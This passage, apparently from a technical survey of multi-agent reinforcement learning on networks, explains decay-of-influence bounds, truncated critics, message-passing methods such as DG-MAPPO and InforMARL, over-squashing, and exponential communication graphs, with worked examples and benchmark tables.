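The weights $w$ can be any non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Every value in the average is within $c\rho^{k+1}$ of the true value, so the average is too.

Truncation can save a lot of memory. If each agent has two states and two actions, a table covering 100 agents needs $4^{100}\approx 1.6\times10^{60}$ entries. A table covering only an agent and its two-hop neighbourhood needs $4^5=1{,}024$ entries on a line, where there are five such agents, but $4^{13}\approx 67$ million on a square grid, where there are 13.

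### Why influence fades

With a discount factor $\gamma$, the property always holds with $\rho=\gamma$. Suppose two starting situations are identical within $k$ hops of agent $i$ and different beyond. Effects spread at most one hop per step, so agent $i$'s state after $t$ steps can depend only on the starting states of agents within $t$ hops. Agent $i$'s expected rewards at times 0 to $k$ are therefore the same in both situations.

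From time $k+1$ on, the expected rewards can differ, but by at most $\bar r$ per step, and discounting shrinks each difference:

$$\big|Q_i-Q_i'\big|\le\sum_{t=k+1}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\bar r=\frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{k+1}$$

This gives $c=\bar r/(1-\gamma)$. The proof holds however strongly neighbours affect each other. Distant agents matter less only because their influence arrives late.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, $c$ is 10, which is also the highest value $Q_i$ can have. If an agent ignores everyone beyond two hops, the error is only guaranteed to be at most $10\times0.9^3=7.29$. To guarantee an error below 1, an agent has to include everyone within 21 hops. On a line, that means 43 agents and a table with about $8\times10^{25}$ entries.

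The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. Suppose agents stand in a long line, each copies the state of the agent to its right at every step, and the last agent never changes. Agent 1 earns 1 point whenever its state is 1. If the agents within $k$ hops all start at 0, agent 1 earns nothing until time $k+1$. From then on it earns 1 point per step if the rest of the line started at 1, and nothing if it started at 0. The discounted returns in these two cases differ by exactly $\gamma^{k+1}/(1-\gamma)$.

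Qu and colleagues add that the model extends to agents that react to their neighbours' states or are directly affected by their neighbours' actions. The argument still holds, but influence can travel faster. If agents react to their neighbours' states, the reward at time $t$ can depend on agents $t+1$ hops away, and the two-hop bound rises from 7.29 to 8.1. If neighbours' actions also affect an agent's next state, influence can travel two hops per step.

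### When influence also weakens on the way

In many systems the effect of a distant event also weakens as it travels. Qu and colleagues capture this with a condition on how quickly each agent's situation stops depending on the start. They use the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Suppose that, under any policy and from any start, the distribution of agent $i$'s state and action at time $t$ is within $c'\mu^t$ of its long-run distribution, with $\mu<1$. Two different starts are then at most $2c'\mu^t$ apart, and the same sum gives

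$$c=\frac{2c'\bar r}{1-\gamma\mu},\qquad \rho=\gamma\mu$$

With $c'=1$ and $\mu=0.5$, $c$ is 3.64 and $\rho$ is 0.45, and the error at two hops is at most 0.33 instead of 7.29.

*Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (Qu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) uses a condition on the strength of the interactions. Let $C_{ij}$ be the largest change, in total variation distance, that a change in agent $j$'s current state can make to the distribution of agent $i$'s next state. For $j=i$, it covers changes in the agent's own state and action. If the $C_{ij}$ for each agent $i$ sum over $j$ to at most $\lambda<1$, the property holds with $c=\bar r/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ and $\rho=\gamma\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.5$, the error at two hops is at most 0.17.

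| Hops included | No extra condition | Start forgotten quickly ($\mu=0.5$) | Weak interaction ($\lambda=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 8.10 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 7.29 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 5.31 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 21 | 0.98 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

Even a small error can matter. If two actions' true values differ by less than 0.66, errors of 0.33 can reverse their order.

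The conditions are also harder to meet than they look. A room that is at 15 degrees now cannot be at 25 a minute later, while a room at 25 can. The influence of the room's current state on its next state therefore has a strength of 1, and the weak-interaction condition fails even if perfectly insulated walls keep the rooms from affecting each other. The same is true of long traffic queues and of a robot whose action fully determines where it goes next.

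The effect of a room's starting temperature does eventually fade, so the other condition may hold, but with $\mu$ close to 1. If $\mu=0.95$ and $c'=1$, the bound at two hops is 8.6, which is looser than the bound with no condition.

### Learning with truncated Q-functions

Qu and colleagues build a learning method on this, called Scalable Actor Critic (not soft actor-critic, which has the same initials). During an episode, each agent updates a table of values for the states and actions within $k$ hops, ignoring agents farther away. The update is the same as in Q-learning, but uses the value of the actions the agents take next instead of the highest value. After the episode, each agent adjusts its policy using the sum of the tables of all agents within $k$ hops. It can leave out the other tables because its own action does not appear in them, as with the terms that Syed and Bai drop. Agents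 exchange information over $k$ hops during training but none while acting. With $k=0$, the method is independent learning.

The guarantee for a learned table is much weaker than for an ideal truncated Q-function. Even with unlimited data, the error can be as large as

$$\frac{2c\,\rho^{k+1}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, this bound is 200 times the earlier one. At two hops it is 1,458 with no extra condition and 66 with $\mu=0.5$, and both are useless on a scale of 10. The bound falls below 1 at 72 hops without the extra condition and at 8 hops with $\mu=0.5$.

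Qu and colleagues prove finite-sample convergence for the policy, which bounds the error after a given number of episodes. The policies approach a point where small changes bring little improvement, but this need not be the best local policy, and truncation leaves an error that more data cannot remove. The number of samples needed depends on how often each combination of states and actions in the neighbourhood occurs, so it grows roughly with the size of the largest table. Each extra hop therefore lowers the truncation error but slows learning. In a dense network, one hop can already include most of the team, and the method then saves almost nothing.

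Their experimental results were far better than these bounds suggest. In one experiment, eight agents stood in a line and only agent 1 could earn a reward, by being in state 1. It was in state 1 if agent 2 had been in state 1 a step earlier. Agents 2 to 7 could reach state 1 only by choosing action 1, which succeeded with certainty if the agent to the right was in state 1 and with probability 0.8 if not. With a discount factor of 0.7, performance improved as $k$ increased, but only slightly beyond one hop.

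The rules of the game explain why. With $k=0$, agents 2 to 8 receive no reward, so they learn nothing. If they all act at random, agent 1 is in state 1 about 44% of the time in the long run. With $k=1$, agent 2 learns from agent 1's table, which raises this to 89%. With $k=2$, agent 3 learns too, and the figure rises to 98%. Each extra hop removes about four fifths of the remaining loss, because an agent's right-hand neighbour changes its chance of success by only 0.2. In the experiment, the loss stopped shrinking beyond four hops, where larger tables were harder to learn and any further gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

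In another test, 36 users on a 6-by-6 grid sent data through shared access points, and a transmission failed if two users picked the same point at once. Including agents one or two hops away beat independent learning, and two hops did only slightly better than one. The method also beat a standard hand-written protocol, even though the protocol knew how reliable each access point was and the learners did not.

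### Rewards without a discount

In some systems, such as communication networks, the aim is a high average reward over the long run. This objective has no discount, so a late effect counts as much as an early one and the argument above no longer applies.

In a variant of the copying line, the last agent's state flips with probability 0.05 at each step. Without a discount, a starting state of 1 instead of 0 adds a total of $1/(2\times0.05)=10$ points to agent 1's expected future reward. A longer line only delays these points, so the last agent matters as much at 100 hops as at 2.

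Qu and colleagues instead use computational difficulty to argue that the decay property cannot hold in general. In their example, each agent picks a colour and earns a reward if none of its neighbours picks the same one. The average reward can reach 1 only if the network has a valid colouring, and no efficient method is known for deciding whether one exists with three or more colours. But the agents choose colours without looking at any state, so each agent's Q-function depends only on its own choice and those of its direct neighbours. The example shows that finding the best policy can be hard even when influence is this local.

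They prove that the exponential decay property holds for average reward when interactions are weak. If the strengths $C_{ij}$ add up to at most $\lambda<1$ for every agent, it holds with $c=\bar r/(1-\lambda)$ and $\rho=\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.5$ and rewards up to 1, ignoring agents more than two hops away causes an error of at most 0.25. They also computed the influence of distant agents exactly in 100 randomly generated lines of ten agents and in small grids, and found that it fell exponentially with distance. However, random transition probabilities seldom produce agents that copy a neighbour or keep their state, which are the cases where decay fails.

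### Local policies against a central one

An agent with a perfect Q-function may still do badly if it cannot see the information it needs when it acts. *Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Qu et al., 2022) compares the best policy when each agent sees only the states within $k$ hops with the best policy when every agent sees all states.

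Localised policy iteration alternates between two stages. The agents first follow their current policies and estimate truncated Q-functions. Each agent then adds up the estimates of all agents within $k$ hops, fills in the states it cannot see with fixed default values, and shifts probability towards actions with higher totals. The objective also includes an entropy bonus with weight $\tau$, which rewards the agents for acting randomly.

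The proof rests on a class of policies in which an agent's choice depends less on others the further away they are. Zhang and colleagues show that an exact improvement step never leads out of this class, so the best central policy is also in it. Cutting that policy off at $k$ hops then costs little:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi^{(k)})\le\frac{\bar r\,(4-3\gamma)}{(1-\gamma)(4-5\gamma)}\cdot\frac{1}{(k+1)^{m}}$$

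$J$ is the expected discounted total reward, including the entropy bonus, and the exponent $m$ grows as interactions get weaker and $\tau$ gets larger. The gap shrinks polynomially with the number of hops, much more slowly than exponentially. With a discount factor of 0.5, rewards up to 1 and $m=1$, the bound is 1.11 at two hops and 0.33 at nine, and it takes 33 hops to get below 0.1. In linear systems with quadratic costs, the gap is known to shrink exponentially, and Zhang and colleagues leave open why the two cases differ.

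The theorem needs a discount factor below 0.8, interaction strengths that add up to less than 0.5, and

$$\tau\ge 6e\,\bar r\,A^2\,\frac{4-3\gamma}{4-5\gamma}$$

where $A$ is the largest number of actions any agent has. With two actions and a discount factor of 0.5, $\tau$ must be at least 109. Each agent can then earn an entropy bonus of up to 75 per step, while the team's average reward is at most 1. The proof also limits how far the best policy can be from random. In a team of ten, it picks each action with a probability between 49.96% and 50.04%. Agents that act almost at random have little use for distant information, so the theorem offers little reassurance about teams that need to act decisively.

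A policy that depends only on nearby agents can also need a critic that covers distant ones. With the settings above, agents on a line that act on information from within two hops would need Q-functions covering 60 hops for the convergence proof to apply. In simulations of a process spreading over a network, the method did well outside these conditions, including with discount factors above 0.8. Zhang and colleagues think the theory excludes such discount factors only because of how the proof works.

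### Pruning the neighbourhood

A $k$-hop neighbourhood can contain a lot of irrelevant information. GSAC, the method in *Causality Meets Locality* (Liang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), first learns which parts of each agent's state affect which others. It then works backwards from an agent's reward, keeping the parts of the agent's own state that enter the reward directly, then the parts of its neighbours' states that affect those, and so on for $k$ hops.

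Suppose each agent on a line has a state made of four yes-or-no facts, only one of which matters to any agent's reward. The five agents within two hops have $16^5=1{,}048{,}576$ joint states, and pruning the other three facts reduces this to $2^5=32$. The table also covers the agents' actions, which GSAC does not prune.

Pruning the input to the Q-function doubles the general bound on the error, and pruning the policy's input as well triples it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the number of hops needed to guarantee an error below 1 rises from 21 to 28 when only the Q-function's input is pruned, and to 32 when both are. Pruning can still be worthwhile, because an unpruned table may be too large to learn.

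Liang and colleagues also bound the number of samples needed to find the causal links. The bound grows almost in proportion to the number of variables in the neighbourhood and with the inverse square of the weakest link's strength, so detecting a link half as strong takes about four times as much data. The agents learn in several environments with the same causal links but different dynamics, then use a few trial runs to estimate how a new environment differs. The finite-sample bound for the critic has a separate term for errors in this estimate, which shrinks with more data. More data does not remove the truncation error, which has the same factor of $2/(1-\gamma)^2$ as in Qu and colleagues' result.

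Tables don't work at all for continuous quantities such as temperature. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs*, replace them with features taken from the dynamics. Suppose the probability of each agent's next state can be written as

$$P(s_i'\mid s_{\mathcal N_i},a_{\mathcal N_i})=\phi_i(s_{\mathcal N_i},a_{\mathcal N_i})\cdot\mu_i(s_i')$$

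where $\phi_i$ and $\mu_i$ are vectors of $d$ numbers and $\mathcal N_i$ here includes agent $i$. A weighted sum of the reward and a set of features can then represent the Q-function. For a whole team of $n$ agents, this could take $d^n$ features. Truncation reduces $n$ to the number of agents within $k$ hops, so with $d=3$ and two hops, a line needs 243 features and a grid about 1.6 million. In tests on heating control and on synchronising oscillators, the features had advantages over ordinary neural networks.

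### Large sparse networks

Even when every agent has few links, the number of agents within $k$ hops can grow quickly with $k$. It grows in proportion to $k$ on a line and to $k^2$ on a grid. In a tree-like network with four links per agent, each agent has 17 agents within two hops, counting itself, and 1,457 within six. If a network of 1,000 agents branches like this, the 21 hops in the general bound include every agent.

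Mean-field control tracks the share of the population in each state rather than each agent individually, much as mean-field Q-learning tracks the average action of an agent's neighbours. This works best when each agent interacts with many others. If every agent is in one of two states with equal probability, the share among 400 independent neighbours has a standard deviation of 0.025, so the population's share describes almost every neighbourhood well. Among four neighbours the standard deviation is 0.25, so the share in a neighbourhood often differs substantially from the population's.

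A mean-field model for a sparse graph therefore has to keep some information about each agent's surroundings. One option is to count the agents in each state at each distance. In the tree, the 17 agents within two hops have $2^{17}=131{,}072$ joint states. If agents at the same distance have about the same effect, the model needs only the agent's own state, the number of its 4 neighbours in state 1, and the number of the 12 agents two hops away in state 1, which gives $2\times5\times13=130$ cases. Ren and colleagues note that Gu and colleagues (2022) propose a decay property for mean-field learning similar to the one for individual agents, which would justify ignoring more distant groups too.

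### Where the theorems stop

All the bounds above assume a fixed graph. If agents move, two robots ten hops apart can become neighbours a few steps later, so influence no longer travels one hop of the original graph per step. Qu and colleagues describe an extension to graphs that change at random, where the probability of a link falls exponentially with distance. A weaker form of decay holds in that setting, but they leave the case of arbitrary changes open. Moving robots are harder still, because their own actions change the graph.

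The graph must also contain every direct influence between agents. MAGIC and CommFormer learn graphs of who sends messages to whom, and these could leave out a direct influence such as the car immediately ahead. A bound based on hops in such a graph would not limit the loss from ignoring distant agents. MAGIC's graph isn't fixed either.

The rewards must be local too. Suppose ten robots stand in a line. At every step, robot 1 sees a new random colour, red or blue, and robot 10 presses a red or a blue button. The team earns 1 point if the colours match. A central policy always succeeds, which is worth 10 points with a discount factor of 0.9. If robot 10 sees only what is within eight hops, its observations don't depend on the current colour, so it is right half of the time and the team gets 5 points. The loss stays at 5 points from zero to eight hops and disappears at nine.

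Better training can't fix this. Passing the colour along the line one robot per step can't either, because the colour would arrive nine steps late. If each colour lasted 20 steps, relaying it would work for more than half of them.

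## How can distant information reach an agent with few links?

For robot 10 to press the right button, the colour has to be passed down the line. The robots can pass it on in several rounds of messages before any of them acts, or pass it one hop per time step and remember what they have received. Another option is to keep the policies local and give distant information only to the critic, during training.

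### Ten robots in a line

The line has nine links, and messages can go both ways, so one round takes 18 messages. (The robots don't know in advance who needs what, so they all send in every round.)

| Route | Messages per time step | Colour reaches robot 10 | Right button if the colour changes every step | Right button if it changes every 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine rounds before acting | 162 | At once | 100% | 100% |
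| Three rounds, with memory | 54 | 2 steps late | 50% | 95% |
| One round, with memory | 18 | 8 steps late | 50% | 80% |
| Critic sees the whole line | 0 | Never | 50% | 50% |

The colour arrives eight steps late here instead of nine because each round comes before the robots act. If the colour lasts 20 steps, robot 10 is right for the last 12 and for half of the first 8.

The critic doesn't help at all in this task, because it only shapes what robot 10 learns in training and can't supply the current colour. Learned behaviour is sometimes enough. In Qu and colleagues' line of eight agents, for example, the agents further along learned an action that helped agent 1, using information they exchanged only in training.

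On this line of ten robots, nine rounds take 162 messages, while direct messages between every pair take only 90. But if the robots are out of radio range, others must relay the direct messages, which takes 330 transmissions. Rounds take fewer transmissions than relaying because each robot merges everything it has heard into one vector, but this merging can lose information. Exponential graphs, covered in the next section, add a few long links to reduce the number of rounds.

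### DG-MAPPO: learning without a central critic

DG-MAPPO, which Shaik and colleagues published in January 2026, uses several rounds per time step, both in training and afterwards. Each agent holds a vector $h_i$ and weighs its neighbours and itself with Brody and Alon's corrected form of graph attention:

$$s_{ij}=q_i^\top\,\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(W_i[h_i\,\|\,h_j]\big)$$

The agent's new vector is then a softmax-weighted sum over the neighbourhood $\mathcal N_i$, which here includes agent $i$. The number of rounds defaults to the number of agents, which is enough for information to cross any connected graph.

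In DGN, all agents share one set of attention parameters. In DG-MAPPO, each agent $i$ trains its own $W_i$ and $q_i$ on its own data. Each agent may then adjust its parameters only to suit itself, so that the agents never form a common picture of the situation. Shaik and colleagues counter this in two ways.

After each gradient step, every agent averages its attention parameters $\psi_i$ with its neighbours':

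$$\psi_i^{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal N_i|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_i}\big(\psi_j-\eta\nabla\ell_j\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\nabla\ell_j$ is the gradient of agent $j$'s own loss. Suppose three agents in a line have values of 1, 2 and 6 for some parameter, and the gradients are zero. One round of averaging gives 1.5, 3 and 4, and the next gives 2.25, 2.83 and 3.5. The gap between the two end agents halves each round.

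Each agent also minimises a loss that aligns its final vector $\hat h_i$ with those of its neighbours:

$$\mathcal L_i=\frac{20}{|\mathcal N_i|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_i}\mathrm{MSE}(\hat h_i,\hat h_j)$$

MSE is the mean squared difference. Every agent is meant to estimate the same global state, so their estimates should agree. Like MAGNet's printed loss, this loss is lowest when the output is useless, for example when all agents produce the same constant vector, so the policy and critic losses have to keep the vectors informative.

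Each agent then joins $\hat h_i$ to its own observation and feeds both into its own policy and critic. The critic predicts the team's future reward, and the agent updates its policy with PPO. There is no central critic or trainer. The agents need a common team reward, but if each receives only its own reward, they can compute the average by passing values between neighbours.

Averaging parameters requires a lot of communication. With vectors of 128 numbers, $W_i$ alone has 32,768 numbers, so sending it once takes as much data as 256 ordinary messages. Shaik and colleagues acknowledge that central training needs less communication if every agent can reach the central learner directly. They describe their method's communication as growing linearly with team size, but this requires a fixed number of rounds. With $N/2$ rounds on a line, a team of $N$ sends $N(N-1)$ messages per time step, the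 same number as if every agent messaged every other agent directly.

### DG-MAPPO on the StarCraft benchmark

The main test was the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which Samvelyan and colleagues released in 2019. Several methods in earlier sections were also tested on it. Each agent controls one unit in a short battle against the game's built-in opponent, and researchers compare the share of battles won. An agent normally sees up to 9 distance units away, and in DG-MAPPO's tests it could communicate over the same range.

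The table shows win rates in percent for five of the ten tasks. HAPPO updates the agents' policies one after another, and MAT-Dec is a version of the multi-agent transformer whose agents act independently.

| StarCraft task | MAPPO | HAPPO | MAT-Dec | DG-MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 88.2 | 77.5 | 83.1 | 88.7 |
| 25 marines against 25 | 100 | 95.0 | 86.9 | 95.3 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots (6h_vs_8z) | 88.4 | 76.2 | 93.8 | 95.0 |
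| Mixed team of 10 against 12 (MMM2) | 81.8 | 88.8 | 91.2 | 98.9 |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 and 6 | 84.3 | 82.8 | 85.3 | 91.9 |

DG-MAPPO had or tied for the best result on nine of the ten tasks. On the task with the largest team, it won 95.3% of battles, while MAPPO won 100%.

These comparisons are less favourable to DG-MAPPO than they look. Shaik and colleagues took the other methods' StarCraft results from earlier papers, so the training conditions may differ. DG-MAPPO's agents also communicate during the battle, while the others act on their own observations. CommFormer is a fairer comparison because its agents communicate too. With all links in place, it had higher win rates than DG-MAPPO on the first, third and fifth tasks in the table. DG-MAPPO comes close to such results without the central training that CommFormer uses.

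Shaik and colleagues also cut the sight and communication range from 9 to 4 and varied the number of hops:

| Task | 1 hop | $N/2$ hops | $N$ hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6h_vs_8z | 77.1% | 83.7% | 83.8% |
| MMM2 | 90.6% | 92.7% | 93.1% |

Going from one hop to $N/2$ hops helped a little, and doubling that to $N$ added almost nothing. Even the 6.6-point gain on 6h_vs_8z is smaller than the standard deviations, which ranged from 7.6 to 10.0. Despite the short range, agents still had about $N/2$ neighbours on average, so a single hop already covered around half the team.

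A simulated running robot is a better test of distance. Each of its six joints is an agent that can communicate only with the joints next to it. The agents learned faster with three hops of communication than with one, and roughly matched centrally trained methods, which Shaik and colleagues ran themselves this time. With six hops, the agents did better than those methods.

DG-MAPPO assumes that the graph stays connected. If robot 5 in the line breaks down, the colour can't reach robot 10, however many rounds are run. In StarCraft, a unit that strays too far from the others is also cut off, and this can happen even when units have many neighbours on average.

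### Memory that carries messages

*Towards Generalizability of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Graphs with Recurrent Message Passing* (Weil, Bao and colleagues, 2024) spreads the rounds of message passing over time steps. The agents are data packets, as in DGN's routing task, but the routers exchange the messages. Each router keeps a vector from one time step to the next. At every step, it uses an LSTM to update the vector with its latest observation, sends the result to its neighbours, and updates the vector again using the sum of what they send. Each packet reads its current router's vector and what that router's neighbours last sent.

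In a preliminary test without packets, each router had to estimate its distance to every other router. The test used 1,000 new networks of 20 routers, in which over 99% of shortest paths had at most eight hops. With one round per step, the mean squared error was:

| Steps per training sequence | After 1 step | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.98 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 3.75 |
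| 16 | 5.02 | 1.02 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

The errors fall as information spreads, then rise once the routers run for longer than they did in training. After 32 steps, routers trained on eight-step sequences had lost most of that improvement. Longer training sequences largely fix this but make training slower.

With limited cable capacity on the same 1,000 networks, the method delivered 2.10 packets per step, compared with 0.67 for a network without memory that ran eight fresh rounds at every step and 2.26 for a shortest-path rule with a view of the whole network. The method fell short of the shortest-path rule partly because some packets travelled in loops. In a check of one trained model without capacity limits, about 12% of test episodes contained packets that never arrived. With limited capacity, preventing packets from revisiting routers raised deliveries to 2.38 per step, but about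 one packet was dropped every ten steps.

Messages mattered much less on a single fixed network, because packets could memorize the routes. In one such network, DGN delivered 2.25 packets per step and DQN, which doesn't communicate, delivered 2.15. This small gap casts doubt on DGN's much larger lead over DQN in the original routing results, which Weil and colleagues could not reproduce. They had also fixed a bug in the original task that let packets skip cables.

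Memory can also work without messages. *Fully Decentralized and Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Control on Networks* (Rogalski and Welikala, 2026) gives each agent a map that stores the last thing it saw at every place. This suits a patrol, where agents revisit places, but it would not let robot 10 fill in a colour it hasn't seen.

### InforMARL: a local policy and a wider critic

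Nayak, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Intelligent Information Aggregation*, trained agents to reach goals without hitting obstacles or each other. In their method, InforMARL, each agent has links to all agents, obstacles and goals within a sensing radius. Two rounds of attention summarise this surrounding graph as a vector $x_i$, so an agent can learn about an obstacle that only its neighbour senses. The policy and critic then receive different inputs:

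$$a_i\sim\pi\big(\cdot\mid o_i,x_i\big),\qquad X=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_i$$

The policy uses the agent's own observation and its local vector. The critic uses $X$, the average of the whole team's vectors, which has the same length for any team size.

After training with ten agents, all ten reached their goals in every one of 100 test episodes. With a recurrent version of MAPPO whose agents saw everything, this happened in 79%. InforMARL's policies also worked in larger teams. These results come from policies trained with three agents:

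| Agents in the test | 3 | 7 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which all reach their goals | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Collisions per agent | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 1.28 |

Success here means only that agents arrive, even if they collide on the way. An episode with 15 agents had about 19 collisions, which would be unacceptable for real drones. Training with ten agents instead of three reduced collisions per agent only to 1.20. Nayak and colleagues attribute the increase in collisions to crowding and suggest a stricter penalty for them.

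It's unclear how much the critic's wider view contributes, because Nayak and colleagues did not test a critic limited to local information. Giving the critic a list of all agents' states instead of their average made little difference with three agents, so the average mainly keeps the critic small and usable for any team size. The task also requires little distant information, since each agent knows where its own goal is. Widening the sensing radius from 0.2 to 0.5 metres helped, but going up to 5 metres added little. Agents move about 0.2 metres per step, so distant ones can't collide soon, much as distant influence arrives late in the decay bounds.

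### Why more rounds can hurt

With fewer than nine rounds and no memory, the colour can't reach robot 10 at all, a problem that *On Oversquashing in Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Dynamical Systems* (2024) calls under-reaching. With exactly nine, it may arrive too faint to use. Suppose each robot repeatedly replaces its vector with a plain average of its own and its neighbours'. After nine rounds, robot 1's original vector has a weight in robot 10's of

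$$\frac12\times\left(\frac13\right)^8=\frac{1}{13{,}122}$$

and everything else comes from the other robots. This is over-squashing, in which information from a growing number of agents has to fit into a vector of fixed length. *Graph Rewiring in GNNs to Mitigate Over-Squashing and Over-Smoothing* (2026) measures it by how much agent $i$'s final vector changes when agent $j$'s starting vector changes, and notes that it is worst where only a few paths connect two parts of a graph. The line has just one path.

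Attention can help. If every robot gave its left-hand neighbour a weight of 0.9, robot 1's weight at robot 10 would be $0.9^9\approx0.39$. But the robots have to learn those weights, and if attention starts out nearly equal, the training signal from robot 10 back to robot 1 is about as faint as the colour information that reaches robot 10.

Further rounds of plain averaging raise robot 1's weight towards 1/14, but as it nears that value, all ten robots' vectors become practically the same. Rusch, Bronstein and Mishra (2023), in *A Survey on Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks*, define over-smoothing as an exponential decrease in the differences between vectors as the number of rounds grows. The same effect occurs with the three agents that averaged their parameters, where ten rounds reduce the gap between the two ends from 5 to 0.005. This is useful for parameters that should match, but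 it removes the differences between vectors that are needed to distinguish one agent's situation from another's.

A learned network can have trouble similar to that of a plain average. *On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks* (2023) proves that over-squashing must occur between distant nodes when the number of rounds is close to the distance between them, and gives conditions under which many more rounds make the training signal vanish. *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) includes a ring test in which one node must learn what another holds. Standard networks gradually failed as the distance between the two nodes increased.

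Mishayev, Amir and colleagues (2025) show in *Short-Range Oversquashing* that the bottleneck can also arise in short-range tasks, so distance isn't its only cause. Removing links would reduce the crowding, but removing too many can cut distant nodes off completely (*Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more*, 2025).

Several multi-agent methods keep an agent's own information from being averaged away. DG-MAPPO feeds the agent's observation into the policy separately, and Gupta and colleagues add each agent's original vector to the result after two rounds, as DICG does. This limits the damage from over-smoothing but doesn't make distant information clearer.

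The best multi-agent evidence on the number of rounds comes from robots finding paths through a warehouse. Vyaltsev, Sagirova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, trained a policy to imitate a central planner, with four rounds of messages per step, then tested it with one to eight. With 192 robots, the results were:

| Rounds in the test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
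|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0% | 0% | 74% | 94% | 91% | 88% | 94% | 94% |
| Collisions | 5,330 | 3,557 | 2,039 | 1,175 | 1,423 | 1,409 | 1,253 | 1,225 |

Four rounds gave the fewest collisions for every team size. Additional rounds seem to hurt performance, but the policy was trained only with four, so the mismatch between training and testing could equally explain the result. Training a separate policy for each number of rounds would show which explanation is right.

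Weil and colleagues did train separate networks for their distance test. With GraphSAGE, a standard graph network, the error rose from 1.16 with 8 rounds to 3.57 with 16, which they attributed to unstable training. With A-DGN, a network designed for long distances, it fell from 1.50 to 1.18, so extra rounds are not harmful in themselves. Neither study measured how alike the vectors became, and *Position* (2026) argues that researchers worry too much about both over-smoothing and over-squashing. However, extra rounds always require more messages. In a Traffic Junction test of five methods, including TarMAC and MAGIC, *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a second round made messages more focused but lowered performance relative to the communication required.

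Relaying may also be a poor replacement for direct links. In mazes with 64 robots, Vyaltsev and colleagues cut the number of neighbours each robot could hear from 12 to 3. Success fell from 87% to 58%, even though the robots could still relay information over four rounds. Here too, the policy had trained with the larger number, 12.

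## Which methods work best with dozens or hundreds of agents?

Vyaltsev and colleagues' warehouse had 192 robots, but most of the other teams described so far were much smaller. MAGNet's experiments used two or three agents, and I2C's used seven. Shaik and colleagues consider 25 agents a large team for learning without a central critic, and they know of no earlier method of that kind that matched central training at that size. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used up to 100 agents, each responsible for one component of a structure, in *Exponential Topology-Enabled Scalable Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Li, Wang and Jin (2026) used up to 10,000 in *Mean-Field Diffuser*.

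The number of agents alone is a poor measure of difficulty. In CoordLight's tests, the New York network has 196 traffic signals, but each has at most four neighbours to consider. In a structure with 100 components, any component can affect the whole structure's risk of failure, so an agent may need to know about all 99 others.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

A comparison of methods for choosing which agents communicate is only fair if the methods have the same communication budget, counting any extra rounds of messages before each action. The agents also need access to the same information. A nearest-neighbour rule uses positions, which some tasks don't have, and some methods use the global state during training while others don't. Differences in the number of parameters or the learning algorithm can produce gains unrelated to the graph. A method with settings from another task will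 also usually look worse than one tuned for the task at hand.

Finally, each method needs several training runs with different random seeds. Twenty test games with one trained policy can show how reliable that policy is, but another training run might produce a much worse one. If five runs have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of their average is $10/\sqrt5 \approx 4.5$ points, so a 3-point lead over another method could easily be luck.

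### An exponential graph for eight agents

Li and colleagues' method, ExpoComm, doesn't try to find the relevant peers. It uses a fixed graph that spreads everyone's information through the team quickly. The agents get numbers from 0 to $N-1$ in an arbitrary order, as if they stood in a ring, and each sends messages to the agents 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places ahead:

$$E_{ij}=1 \quad\text{if}\quad (j-i)\bmod N\in\{1,2,4,\dots,2^{\lfloor\log_2(N-1)\rfloor}\}$$

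With eight agents, the distances are 1, 2 and 4. Agent 0 sends to agents 1, 2 and 4, and agent 5 sends to agents 6, 7 and 1. That makes 24 links, compared with 56 if every agent sent to every other.

This is the static exponential graph. In the one-peer version, each agent sends only one message per step and moves on to the next distance each time:

| Step | Distance | Agent 0 sends to | Agents with agent 0's information |
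|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Agent 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 2 | Agent 2 | 0 to 3 |
| 3 | 4 | Agent 4 | 0 to 7 |

The number of informed agents doubles at every step. This works because hops of 1, 2 and 4, using each at most once, can cover every distance from 1 to 7. For example, information travels five places ahead in a hop of 1 and a hop of 4.

With 100 agents, the distances are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Each agent has seven links in the static graph, so the team has 700, compared with 9,900 in a complete graph. The one-peer version uses 100 links per step and reaches everyone in seven steps. (The paper's formula for the size of the static graph, $N\lfloor\log_2(N-1)\rfloor$, gives 600, because it counts one distance too few. The printed rule for the one-peer graph has the same slip. With eight agents it would alternate between distances 1 and 2 and never use 4.)

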